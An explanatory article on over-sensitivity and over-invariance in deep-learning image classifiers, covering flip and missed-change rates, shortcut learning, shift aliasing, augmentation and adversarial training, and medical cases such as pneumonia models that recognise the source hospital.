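# Invariance failures in vision classifiers and how to detect them before deployment

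## Two ways a vision classifier can misjudge a change in an image

A vision classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "nodule" or "no nodule" for a chest X-ray, or "red", "yellow" or "green" for a photograph of a traffic light. Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks. Their developers adjust a very large set of internal numbers until the program reproduces the labels on many example images, rather than writing the rules by hand. In use, the images constantly vary for reasons unrelated to the class, such as a hospital's new scanner or rain on the road.

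The classifier should keep its answer through changes like these, but change it when the nodule is gone or the light has turned green. Deep networks fail at both. A classifier is over-sensitive if its answer changes when the correct label does not, and over-invariant if its answer stays the same when the correct label changes. Most of the early research dealt with over-sensitivity. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that over-invariance is just as real, and that the two errors are complementary.

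### From image to answer

A vision classifier passes an image's pixel values through many layers of arithmetic to produce one number per class. A last step, the softmax, converts these numbers into positive scores that add up to one. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score.

A clear example is the network in *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs* (Filice and Frantz, 2019), which takes an X-ray of part of an arm or leg and returns scores for "left", "right" and "unknown". The technologist marks the side by placing a small lead letter, L or R, in the picture, and "unknown" is for images where the letter is missing or unreadable. A hospital can set a threshold and act on an answer only if its score is high enough. The network wrongly put eight "unknown" X-rays into another class, all with scores below 83%, so a threshold of 83% would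 have rejected those answers. A higher threshold also leaves more images without an answer.

The usual way to test such a system is to set aside some of the collected images at random, train on the rest, and count how many of the held-out images the classifier gets right. Filice and Frantz trained on 9,437 images, used 3,146 more to tune the training, and kept 2,822 for the test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) points out that a good result supports only a claim about average performance on future images from the same source. The test images share whatever the training images have in common. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* lists hospital, time period and ethnicity among the things such an internal test holds fixed.

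Distribution shift is any difference between the images used in development and those encountered in use. It can greatly reduce a classifier's performance. In *AI-Assisted Detection of Supraspinatus Tendon Pathologies Using a Hierarchical Deep Learning Model*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a system to grade damage to a shoulder tendon on MRI scans. It caught 68.1% of the partial tears and diseased tendons in the held-out test, but 45.5% in scans from institutions that had contributed nothing to development. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only 11 cases, but many projects never test on outside data at all. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 213 studies and found that 18.8% had done so. None reported a robustness metric, such as the drop in performance under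 added noise.

### Nuisance changes, relevant changes and the oracle

To show that an answer should have changed, somebody has to know the correct label of the altered image. Whatever settles that label is the oracle, and in practice it is usually a group of human experts. Write $x$ for the original image, $x^*$ for the changed one, $f$ for the classifier's answer and $O$ for the oracle's label. A nuisance change leaves the label alone, so $O(x^*) = O(x)$. A relevant change alters it, so $O(x^*) \neq O(x)$. The two failures are then:

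- **Over-sensitivity:** $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$ while $O(x^*) = O(x)$.
- **Over-invariance:** $f(x^*) = f(x)$ while $O(x^*) \neq O(x)$.

| Task | Over-sensitivity | Over-invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: "nodule" or "no nodule" | A new scanner makes the picture slightly brighter, and the answer goes from "nodule" to "no nodule" | An editor erases the nodule, and the answer is still "nodule" |
| Traffic light: "red", "yellow" or "green" | Light rain starts, and the answer goes from "red" to "green" | The light turns from red to green, and the answer is still "red" |

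The oracle also needs an option for images that belong to no class, since some edits produce them. A traffic light with a green lamp at the top, where red belongs, is at best a doubtful case. *TigAug* (2025), a method for testing traffic-light detectors, avoids this by swapping the colour and then turning the whole light upside down, so that red stays at the top. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define an oracle that can put an image in a "garbage class", and a change that leads there does not count towards over-invariance. To label their own altered images of handwritten digits, they asked a panel of people and accepted a new label only if more than 70% agreed on it.

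Correct labels are harder to get for edited medical images. Chen and colleagues confirmed their full-thickness tears against surgical reports, which is about as reliable as a label can be. An edited scan doesn't show a real patient's anatomy, so surgery can't confirm its label, which has to come from expert readers or from knowledge of how the scan was edited.

Both definitions compare two images, so an error on one image counts as over-sensitivity or over-invariance only once the tester says which image it is being compared with. Suppose a classifier outputs "nodule" for an X-ray that has none. The error is over-sensitivity if the reference is a slightly darker copy on which the classifier correctly answered "no nodule". It is over-invariance if the reference is a version of the same X-ray that does contain a nodule, and the classifier answered "nodule" there too. Jacobsen and colleagues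 make this point formally, showing that the same misclassified image can be reached from either reference. The two images must also differ by a specific change. As Tramèr and colleagues note, if any two images could form a pair, a digit 3 that the classifier takes for an 8 would pair with any correctly read 8 and count as over-invariance, and the term would mean no more than "error".

Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Developers want a classifier to be invariant to nuisance changes, and "invariance failure" covers both too little invariance and too much. Much of the research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model fail. Papers on these use "perturbation-based" or "sensitivity-based" adversarial examples for over-sensitivity, and "invariance-based" adversarial examples or "excessive invariance" for over-invariance. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large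 Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses "Oracle-Invariant" and "Oracle-Sensitive", where the adjective describes the true label, not the classifier, so a successful "Oracle-Invariant" attack exposes over-sensitivity.

### The same change can be harmless or decisive

Whether an image change is a nuisance depends on the classifier's task. In the shoulder system of Chen and colleagues, a surgeon can diagnose a torn tendon just as well in a mirror image, so a left-right flip is a nuisance for the tear classifiers. The researchers removed it by mirroring every left shoulder into a right one, 406 of the 1,192 scans. They trained another classifier to find the left shoulders, and its answer must change when an image is flipped.

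Flipping is a standard way to multiply training images, and it does no harm for most photographs of objects, but it can change the meaning of a road sign. *Traffic Sign Recognition Dataset and Data Augmentation* (2023) gives the example of left-turn and right-turn signs. When Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) added randomly flipped signs to the training set in *CURE-TSR*, recognition performance fell by 6.78%. They attributed the drop mainly to the asymmetry of the signs, which is plausible because their 14 sign types include both "no left" and "no right". However, some of the flips were vertical, so the figure does not isolate the effect of horizontal mirroring.

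Colour works the same way. A network that ignores colour copes well with odd lighting but fails when it has to tell red cars from yellow ones, an example from *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020). *Feature Dropout* (2022) adds the examples of bird species, which often differ in colour, and time of day, which a classifier has to judge largely from brightness.

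Whether a change in size matters depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. Doctors assess an enlarged heart from the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. *Deep Learning Models for Calculation of Cardiothoracic Ratio from Chest Radiographs* (2021) describes networks that outline both to compute it. Enlarging the whole X-ray by a tenth doesn't change this ratio, but enlarging only the heart does, and may change the diagnosis. Enlarging the whole image could still matter for a classifier that sorts nodules by diameter.

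The same kind of change can also be a nuisance when it is small and relevant when it is large. According to *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022), rotations of 1 to 30 degrees can help in training for most classification tasks, but large rotations are unsafe for digits because they can turn a 6 into a 9. So a list of harmless changes does not carry over from one project to the next. Testers record these decisions as metamorphic relations, which are rules for how the output should respond when the input changes in a given way.

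### Flip rate and missed-change rate

Each failure has a simple measure. The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes under a given nuisance change $g$. For $N$ images,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(g(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)\},$$

where the bold 1 counts one if the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. The missed-change rate is the share of image pairs differing by a relevant change on which the classifier gives both images the same answer. For $M$ such pairs,

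$$\text{missed-change rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_j^*) = f(x_j)\}.$$

The missed-change rate takes more work to measure than the flip rate, because the oracle must confirm that the two images in each pair have different labels. The flip rate can be measured without labels once someone has established that the change is a nuisance.

Here is an invented example. A hospital tests a nodule classifier on 1,000 held-out chest X-rays, and it gets 950 right, an accuracy of 95%. The testers rotate every image by a few degrees, too little to affect the diagnosis, and 120 answers change. The flip rate is 12%. They then take 100 X-rays on which the classifier correctly answered "nodule", and a radiologist erases the nodule from each. On 30 of the edited images the answer is still "nodule", so the missed-change rate is 30%. (With only 100 pairs, a 95% confidence interval runs from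 roughly 22% to 40%.)

A second accuracy figure, taken on the rotated images, would have only partly revealed the 120 flips. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate flips into harmful ones (right to wrong), corrections (wrong to right), and changes from one wrong answer to another. The fall in accuracy equals the harmful flips minus the corrections, so the two partly cancel. If 80 of the hospital's flips were harmful and 40 were corrections, accuracy would drop only from 95% to 91%. Many reviewers would accept that drop, although the answer for about one patient in eight changes when the image is rotated. With 120 flips, accuracy on the rotated images could be anywhere from 83%, if every flip were harmful, to 93%, if all 50 of the original wrong answers were corrected.

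The choice of starting images also matters for the erased nodules. If the testers had included X-rays whose nodule the classifier missed in the original, it would probably have labeled both images "no nodule" in most of those pairs. These pairs count as missed changes under the formula, but they are also ordinary missed nodules. Testers should report whether the classifier labeled the originals correctly.

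Neither rate means much without the other. A classifier that answers "no nodule" for every image has a flip rate of zero, which looks like perfect stability, but a missed-change rate of 100%. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use such a constant classifier to argue that accuracy, sensitivity and invariance need to be controlled together. Accuracy alone does not always expose the problem, because if 950 of the 1,000 X-rays show no nodule, the constant classifier also scores 95%. A program that tosses a coin for every image would on average miss only half of the relevant changes, but its flip rate would be 50%. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026), on a quite different task, also reports accuracy alongside the share of changed predictions, to distinguish useful invariance from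 constant output.

Published flip rates can mislead in two ways. First, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) calls the plain share of changed answers the "Flip Probability" and, in most of its tests, computes it between successive frames of a gradually changing image. Its "Flip Rate" is that share divided by the share for AlexNet, an older network, so a "Flip Rate" of 50% means half as many flips as AlexNet, which could be a small number of images. Second, a flip rate counts only changes of class. As Wei and colleagues point out, an image can stay correctly classified while its score falls below the threshold for acceptance, and a system that acts only on accepted answers will then behave differently even though the class has not changed.

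An ordinary test set contains few or no matched pairs, so testers have to make or find them. A stress test is an evaluation on images that testers have altered or selected to expose a suspected weakness. D'Amour and colleagues use the term for tests on matched pairs, comparisons between subgroups of patients, and tests on shifted data.

Erasing the nodules tests whether the classifier relies on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. The lead letter in Filice and Frantz's X-rays is legitimate evidence when the task is to tell left from right. But if a nodule classifier relied on the letter because one hospital with many cancer patients used a distinctive one, the letter would be a shortcut, and erasing the nodule would not change the classifier's answer. Each edited X-ray is also a counterfactual image, a version of a real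 image showing how it would look if one named attribute were different. Changing only one attribute is hard. If the radiologist's eraser leaves a smooth patch where the nodule was, the classifier may respond to the patch, and the missed-change rate no longer measures what the hospital wanted to know.

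## How training produces the wrong invariances

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to lower a loss, which measures how badly its answers fit the labels on the example images. The usual loss has no term that distinguishes nuisance changes from relevant ones. The changes a classifier learns to ignore therefore depend on the training images, the network's architecture and the alterations developers make to the images during training, and any of these can produce the wrong invariances.

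### Any feature that predicts the label will do

Most classifiers are trained to minimize cross-entropy loss. For a single image, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the softmax score of the correct class, so a score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a score of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. Once the scores on the training images are near one, further training can reduce the loss almost no further, whichever features produced those scores. If a corner marker appeared in every training X-ray with a nodule and in no others, a network that used only the marker could bring the loss close to zero.

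Jacobsen and colleagues put this in terms of mutual information. The quantity $I(a;b)$ measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. They worked with an invertible network, which turns the $d$ pixel values of an image into $d$ output numbers from which one can recompute the image exactly. For $C$ classes, the first $C$ outputs, $z_s$, are the logits, meaning the class scores before the softmax. The remaining outputs, $z_n$, hold everything else about the image and have no influence on the answer. Because the network loses nothing, the information that the image $x$ carries about the label $y$ splits exactly:

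$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s).$$

Cross-entropy training raises the first term on the right. Once that term accounts for the whole total, the second is zero, so $z_n$ adds no information about the label once $z_s$ is known. But $z_n$ may still contain plenty of information about the label on its own. Suppose half of the X-rays show a nodule and the marker appears on exactly those, so the label carries one bit of information. A network whose logits encode only the marker has $I(y;z_s) = 1$ and $I(y;z_n \mid z_s) = 0$, which is a perfect result by this measure. The nodule is encoded in $z_n$ and would also give one bit on its own. If the hospital stops using the marker, the logits carry no information about the disease, and the classifier ignores $z_n$, which contains the evidence a doctor would use.

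To find out whether trained networks behave like this, the researchers combined the logits of one image, A, with the $z_n$ of another, B, and ran the network backwards to produce a picture. They did this on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and on MNIST, which has small grey images of handwritten digits. In both cases the pictures looked like B, and a person would put them in B's class, but their logits were exactly those of A, so the network gave them the same probabilities as A for every class. The network was otherwise a fairly ordinary classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% on the ImageNet validation images, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, two widely used networks. On MNIST, a separate classifier that saw only $z_n$ had an error rate of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the logits, so the ignored outputs identified the digit at least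 as well as the ones in use.

Invertible networks are unusual, so the group repeated the attack on a standard ResNet-152. Because this network has no exact inverse, they adjusted the pixels of an image in 3,000 small steps until its logits nearly matched those of a different image. Again, they could change the content almost at will. A scanner or a car's camera would never produce these composites, so they show how much a network can ignore but don't measure how often it makes mistakes in use.

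Jacobsen and colleagues proposed a remedy, independence cross-entropy, which uses the same split in the other order, $I(y;x) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s \mid z_n)$. A second classifier is trained to predict the label from $z_n$, and the main network is trained to make that impossible. If $I(y;z_n)$ falls to zero, all the information about the label must be in the logits. On MNIST, the error of a classifier given $z_n$ rose to 27.7%, while the error of the logits stayed at 0.38%. Swapping $z_n$ now changed the handwriting style but not the digit. The proof assumes that $z_n$ is no more informative about the label on new images than it was in training, which nobody can guarantee for a new hospital. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* that Jacobsen and colleagues also do not report how the new loss affects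 over-sensitivity.

### One shortcut, two failures

A classifier that relies on the marker instead of the nodule fails in two ways. Its answer stays the same when someone erases the nodule, and it changes to "nodule" when someone adds the marker to a healthy patient's X-ray. A tester who tries only one of these edits will miss the other failure.

Jacobsen and colleagues added to each MNIST training image a single pixel whose position gave away the digit, then tested on images without it. A ResNet that had made no errors in training got 73.8% of the test images wrong, although the digits themselves had not changed. Their invertible network got 57.1% wrong with ordinary cross-entropy and 34.7% with the new independence loss. The reported improvement of about 38 points compares the invertible network trained with the new loss to the ResNet. On the same architecture, the new loss reduces the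 error by 22 points.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels but people cannot see. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and recompressed the training images, varying how often an image got its class's setting rather than a random one. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version. The stronger the link between setting and class, the more accurately a simple classifier could predict the JPEG setting from the network's internal representation. The amount of resizing and the camera's manufacturer also became easier to predict, although neither had anything to do with the planted link.

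When compression in the training images was strongly linked to class, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed by the same class-by-class rule. This makes a random split misleading, because the held-out images share the link and a model can score well by relying on it. A hospital could unknowingly create a similar link by sending its sickest patients to one scanner.

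Weaker links of this kind already exist in the data behind large pretrained models. In about 40 million captioned web photographs with camera data, Stojnić and colleagues found, for example, that photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They drew three training sets of 6.4 million photographs each, with a weak, natural or strong association between topic and camera settings. The networks trained on the strong set were the most affected by camera type when matching images by content, and the worst at recognising content. The researchers also made several finished models, including CLIP and DINOv2, less sensitive to JPEG traces by training a small extra layer to strip the traces from their output.

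*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested whether bigger models rely less on shortcuts, using 194 public vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. These models learn from captioned web images and, with no further training, classify a picture by choosing the description that matches it best. One task was to tell blonde from non-blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender. The other, UrbanCars, was to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures, where the background and an added object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can both point to the wrong answer. Each model's score was its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, such as country cars in fully urban surroundings.

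Larger models tended to score higher on ordinary ImageNet accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean that larger models always do better) and on hair colour (0.48), but size was almost unrelated to scores on UrbanCars (0.05). When only the size of the image network differed, the larger one scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, although the individual UrbanCars results split almost evenly between gains and losses. Training data mattered more. Models trained on a curated set of about two billion images averaged 78.7% in their worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, which is probably too strong because the two averages cover different models. But curated data generally did better in their comparisons on matched architectures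 too.

Models that answer free-form questions about images have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns, which often led even the best models to answer incorrectly. Further training on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not seen but lowered their overall performance.

### Subsampling and one-pixel shifts

Unlike shortcuts, which come from the data, some over-sensitivity comes from the architecture. The clearest case is the sensitivity of convolutional networks to small shifts. For years people commonly assumed that shifts did not affect these networks, because they apply the same small filter at every position in the image. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the filter's output moves too, and an average over all positions should stay the same.

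The reasoning fails because networks also subsample, keeping only some positions to save computation. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example with max-pooling, a common step that replaces neighbouring values with the largest of them. With width 2 and stride 2, max-pooling takes the larger value of a pair, then moves two places. The signal 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 splits into the pairs (0,0), (1,1), (0,0), (1,1), which gives the output 0,1,0,1. If the signal is shifted by one place, with the value dropped from one end returning at the other, the pairs become (0,1), (1,0), (0,1), (1,0), and the output is 1,1,1,1.

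| | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 | 0,1,1,0,0,1,1,0 |
| Max-pooling | 0,1,0,1 | 1,1,1,1 |
| Max-pooling with a blur | 0.5,1,0.5,1 | 0.75,0.75,0.75,0.75 |

The pooled values add up to 2 in one case and 4 in the other, so even a sum over all positions changes when the input shifts. Max-pooling has two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position, which gives 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1 and moves along with the input. The second keeps every other value, which gives 0,1,0,1 or 1,1,1,1 depending on where it starts. The values vary too quickly for so few samples to represent them, which engineers call aliasing. The standard fix is to blur before discarding any values. If each value is replaced with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, both versions add up to 3.

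Real networks repeat this step many times. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, calculated that InceptionResNetV2 shrinks the image by a factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only one shift in 3,600. They then moved 1,000 ImageNet images by a single pixel, a change no person could see. For VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the flip rate was between 5% and 14% on ordinary crops and between 11% and 29% on images shrunk and placed on a black background.

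Zhang's blur raised the consistency of ResNet-50 under shifts by up to 2.1 points and, unexpectedly, its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. But Azulay and Weiss found that networks with the blur still changed their answer about 15% of the time on shrunken images. They attribute this to later steps in the network, which can undo the blur's benefit. In one of their examples, a blurred and subsampled signal comes out as 0,4,4,0 at one position and 1,6,1,0 at the next, both of which add up to 8. Many networks then set values below some threshold to zero. If the threshold is 5, the first version becomes all zeros, while the 6 remains in the second.

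Those tests used networks that are now old. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, ran similar ones on models trained on very large image collections, moving the crop one pixel within a larger picture to imitate a slight turn of the camera. A random one-pixel shift changed the predicted class for 2.4% of images with DINOv2, 5.6% with OpenCLIP and 5.5% with an ordinary ResNet-50. With the worst one-pixel shift for each image, the figures rose to 6.6%, 14.6% and 13.6%. The paper also reports that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of images, but that figure comes from a much stricter test. It counts the images for which the worst shift changes which of 1,300 images *of the same class* has the most similar representation. Such changes matter more for image search than for a classifier with a fixed list of classes.

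Newer architectures still have this problem. Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches, now compete with convolutional networks, but Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, describe them as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional ones. They propose a redesigned transformer to reduce this sensitivity. DINOv2 is also a vision transformer, and its low flip rate suggests that extensive training can partly compensate for the sensitivity. Shifman and Weiss also offer a fix that needs no retraining. It uses a fixed rule to pick one crop from each image, so two slightly shifted copies usually produce the same crop. For DINOv2, this cut the worst-case flip rate from 6.6% to about 1.2% and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

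### Augmentation teaches invariances, including wrong ones

If the architecture does not supply an invariance, developers usually try to teach it to the network. In data augmentation, they add altered copies of the training images (shifted, flipped, cropped, recoloured) and give each copy the label of its original. The loss then penalises the network for changing its answer. The network may still learn the invariance only for some images, or it may learn an invariance that is wrong for the task.

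Azulay and Weiss found that networks trained on randomly shifted crops learned shift invariance only partially. When a test image closely resembled the training images, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer, but for the least typical images the flip rate approached 30%. ImageNet photographs vary little in how they frame their subjects. Nearly all the Tibetan terriers, for instance, are centred close-ups of a dog's face, so a network can fit the training set perfectly without learning anything about shifted terriers in the distance. In another experiment, on small images, augmentation helped mainly within the range of changes used in training.

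Large pretrained models also have these gaps. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested a simple classifier on top of DINOv2 that assigns each pixel of a photograph to an object class. Its score for overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.762 on normal images, 0.760 on images shifted with wrap-around, and 0.476 on upside-down images. A version of the network that encodes position differently reached only 0.499 on the upside-down images, so position encoding does not explain most of the drop. A shortage of upside-down scenes in the training data is a likelier cause, but the experiment did not test this.

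Random mirroring during training can make a classifier invariant to a difference it is meant to detect. Suppose the developers had trained the left-shoulder classifier on the previous section's 406 left and 786 right scans, flipping each scan half the time and keeping its label. An image that looks like a left shoulder would then be either an unflipped left scan or a flipped right one. If a mirrored left shoulder looks like a right one, and vice versa, the ratio of left to right labels is 406 to 786 whichever way the image faces. The loss is therefore lowest when the network gives every scan a 34% score for "left". It would label every scan "right", with an accuracy of 66% and a missed-change rate of 100%.

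The damage here is obvious, but it is harder to spot when only some classes suffer. Random colour changes, known as colour jitter, do no harm to most object classes but weaken the evidence for any class defined by redness, such as an inflamed patch of skin or a red traffic light. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, if accuracy on one class falls from 70% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.02 percentage points. The drop that Temel and colleagues measured after adding flipped road signs is also an average, and most of the harm may fall on the few signs whose meaning depends on direction. Developers who augment their data should therefore compare accuracy class by class, with and without each alteration.

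Cropping can create shortcuts. A random crop that keeps a quarter of an X-ray's area will, on average, miss a small nodule three times out of four, but the crop is still labeled "nodule". The network can fit these crops only by finding something else in the picture that goes with the label, perhaps the marker or the traces of a particular scanner.

An augmentation that makes a classifier ignore irrelevant variation can also make it ignore information the task needs. Stojnić and colleagues tried various augmentations on ImageNet and found that combining colour jitter, blurring and conversion to grey was the most effective way to make a ResNet-50 less sensitive to camera and compression traces. Someone building a classifier for skin inflammation might want that protection against a new camera, but the same augmentations would discard some of the colour information needed for diagnosis.

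### Robustness training can overshoot

Adversarial training is an extreme form of augmentation. At each step, a program searches within a chosen distance, or radius, of the original image for the alteration that most increases the network's error. The network then trains on the altered image with the original label. The method assumes that no alteration within that radius changes the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail, and that the classifier then becomes over-invariant.

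They argue that the numerical distance between images doesn't match the difference in meaning. Suppose an invented X-ray has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and distance is measured in the usual way, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Erasing a nodule of 20 by 20 pixels, with a change of 0.2 in each, gives a distance of 4. Brightening the entire image by 0.01, which no radiologist would care about, gives a distance of 10. No training radius avoids both of the resulting failures. A radius below 4 gives the classifier no protection against the brightening, while a radius of 10 requires it to ignore both the brightening and the removal of the nodule.

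In principle, this could be solved with a measure of distance that places every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. But anyone who had such a measure could classify every new image correctly by finding its nearest labeled neighbour. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the measure is as hard as solving the original classification task perfectly.

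The researchers tested the argument on MNIST with a model proven to classify at least 87% of the test images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. They then looked for changes within this limit that would make people see a different digit. A program made 100 altered images by moving each original towards a similar-looking training image of another digit, and one of the researchers drew 50 more by hand. A panel of 40 people labeled the altered images. The model agreed with the panel on 60% of the automated images according to the paper's introduction (63% according to its results section) and on 12% of the hand-drawn ones.

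The figure for automated examples looks better than it should because much of the agreement between the model and the panel comes from attacks that failed. The panel judged that only 37 of the 100 examples had changed the digit, and the model kept the original label on 96. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but it guarantees that the model's answer stays constant, which is wrong for many of these images.

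Ordinary training did less harm. On the automatically generated examples that changed the digit at a limit of 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while a defended model called Binary-ABS agreed 8% of the time. When the researchers trained networks for different radii, agreement with people fell as the radius increased. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended one.

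A model with such a defect does well on the normal test set because MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and halfway forms between a 3 and an 8 hardly occur. The tidiness also creates shortcuts that survive a lot of noise. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though it would be a poor one for digits in general. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training made the robust models agree with people more often, but still less often than the undefended network did.

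Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to large alterations. Their argument about distance also applies to other tasks where a small object decides the label, such as detecting most lung nodules or distant traffic lights. Their measurements do not automatically carry over, because models for natural images were not nearly robust enough to show the effect. The paper also acknowledges contrary evidence from other researchers, who found it *harder* to match the logits of two different-looking images in a robust network than in an ordinary one. That finding is compatible with the MNIST results, which concern the final answer under limited changes rather than the logits under unlimited ones, but it rules out any simple claim that robustness training always increases invariance.

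In 2023 Rauter and colleagues tried to train against both failures at once, again on MNIST. They used 500 of the automatically generated examples that change the digit. The generating program's labels were unreliable, so they asked ten people to relabel the images. The table shows accuracy on normal test images, on 100 images altered to provoke over-sensitivity, and on the 100 hand-made images from Tramèr and colleagues that test for over-invariance.

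| Training | Normal images | Over-sensitivity test | Over-invariance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial (against over-sensitivity) | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then digit-changing examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at the same time | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once is a reasonable compromise, but it does worse than adversarial training on one test and worse than ordinary training on the other. With only 100 images per test, the gap between 67% and 71% could be chance. Labels mattered far more. When the researchers trained the ordinary network further on the digit-changing examples with the program's labels, its accuracy on normal images fell to 7.9%. Anyone adding edited medical images to a training set will probably need experts to label them.

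### Equal test scores, different invariances

A marker and a nodule can fit the same training data equally well, so the data do not determine which one a network will use. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out images but behave differently in use. In their experiments, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training images, produced models with nearly the same test accuracy but clearly different results on stress tests.

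In a related case, Jacobsen and colleagues trained two invertible MNIST networks with the same architecture and training images, changing only the loss. Their error rates were 0.39% and 0.38%. In one network, virtually any digit could be turned into any other without changing the logits, while in the other the same manipulation changed only the style of the writing.

Among current pretrained models the differences can be much larger. Sarridis and colleagues list three with ImageNet accuracies of 85.0%, 83.1% and 83.0%. In their worst UrbanCars group, these models scored 73.6%, 86.4% and 31.2% respectively. The last score is worse than random guessing, because the task has two possible answers. These models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison is less controlled than the one between networks that differed only in their seed. Someone choosing between them on ImageNet accuracy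 would still miss these differences. A team that retrains its classifier or replaces the pretrained model it is built on therefore has to repeat the stress tests, even if test accuracy has not changed.

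## Failures found in medical image classifiers

Researchers have found much the same fault in real classifiers for X-rays and skin photographs as in the hypothetical nodule classifier that relies on a corner marker. The best-known cases date from 2018 to 2021, and most involve DenseNet-121, a convolutional network from 2017. They still matter because the faults came mainly from how hospitals collect and label images, which using a newer network does not change.

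Most of these studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Pneumonia models that recognise the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. It trained a DenseNet-121 on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two places and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

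The AUC of 0.931 on the combined images was already misleading. The same network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined AUC is higher than either because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled "pneumonia", against 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using anything in the images themselves, has an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images from the NIH, so if each pneumonia image is paired with each non-pneumonia image, this rule puts roughly 73% of pairs in the right order and fewer than 2% in the wrong one. The rest are ties, which count half.

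The pixels of an X-ray reveal which hospital it came from, so a network can use a rule that depends on the hospital. A second network, trained to name the source of an X-ray, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 96% of those from Indiana. The metal letters that technologists place in the picture helped, but erasing them would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

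The problem can also arise inside one hospital. Another network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. Zech and colleagues discovered why only when they inspected the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive held the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the type of machine predicted the disease.

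The researchers tested whether pneumonia networks use the hospital an image came from as a cue. They built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, with half the patients from each of two hospitals. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

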